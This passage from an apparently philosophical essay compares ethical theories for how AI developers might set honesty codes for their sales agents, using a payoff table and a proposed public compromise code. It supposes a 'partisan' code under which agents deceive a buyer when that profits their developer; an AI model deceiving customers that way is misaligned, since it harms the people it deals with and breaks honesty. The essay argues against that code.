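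Uncertainty strengthens the buyer's case even for a consequentialist. A would know it was deceiving her, while the 2 units saved elsewhere would be an estimate, probably made by a company that profits from the deception. The consequentialist's answer also fails whenever an honest code does as well as the partisan one. A and B can produce 11 without deceiving anyone if one is guarded and the other moderate, or 10 if both are guarded.

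### One public code for the actual cooperators

In light of these figures, the willing developers could compromise by publishing one code and all following it. Of the codes they could openly defend, they would choose the one that is best for them as a group, given how the other developers behave. This excludes the partisan code, because a company that announced that its agents lie when lying benefits it would make their lies useless and invite lawsuits.

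The code might require signatories to be moderate if at least three developers have signed and guarded if fewer have. Hooker and Fletcher point out that a code with separate instructions for each level of acceptance, for example 100, 99 and 98 per cent of people, would take a great deal of effort to teach, but this one needs only a single condition. As with the earlier pledge, everyone can see who has signed before choosing a code, so each group of signatories gets one definite instruction. The table assumes that signatories keep their word, that everyone else is partisan, and that the guarded code offers no improvement when three or four developers cooperate.

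| Signatories | Best total they could produce | Total if they are always moderate | Total under the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A and B | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The compromise keeps the features of rule consequentialism that matter most to the buyer. Every signatory has the same text, she can read it, and none of their agents may lie to her. But the compromise no longer judges everyone by a code chosen for general acceptance. C never signed, so it violates no clause by deceiving her.

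The standard takes from cooperative utilitarianism the idea of choosing a code for the people actually taking part. It also needs Regan's demand that each developer be ready to join. Without that demand, all four could decline to sign, stay at 8 and break no rule. The standard loses adaptability, the guarantee that those who satisfy a theory do the best they can as a group. A and B produce 10 when they could have produced 11 by taking different roles.

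Like act consequentialism, the compromise takes account of how others behave, but it does not let a developer choose its own best reply. If A is alone, it produces 7 instead of 8. The loss is larger if someone signs dishonestly. If A, B and C sign and C stays partisan, A and B get 6 instead of the 10 they could have had under the guarded code. They could limit the damage with a clause letting them change codes once an outside evaluator confirms a breach, but until then they would have to keep following a code they knew was doing harm.
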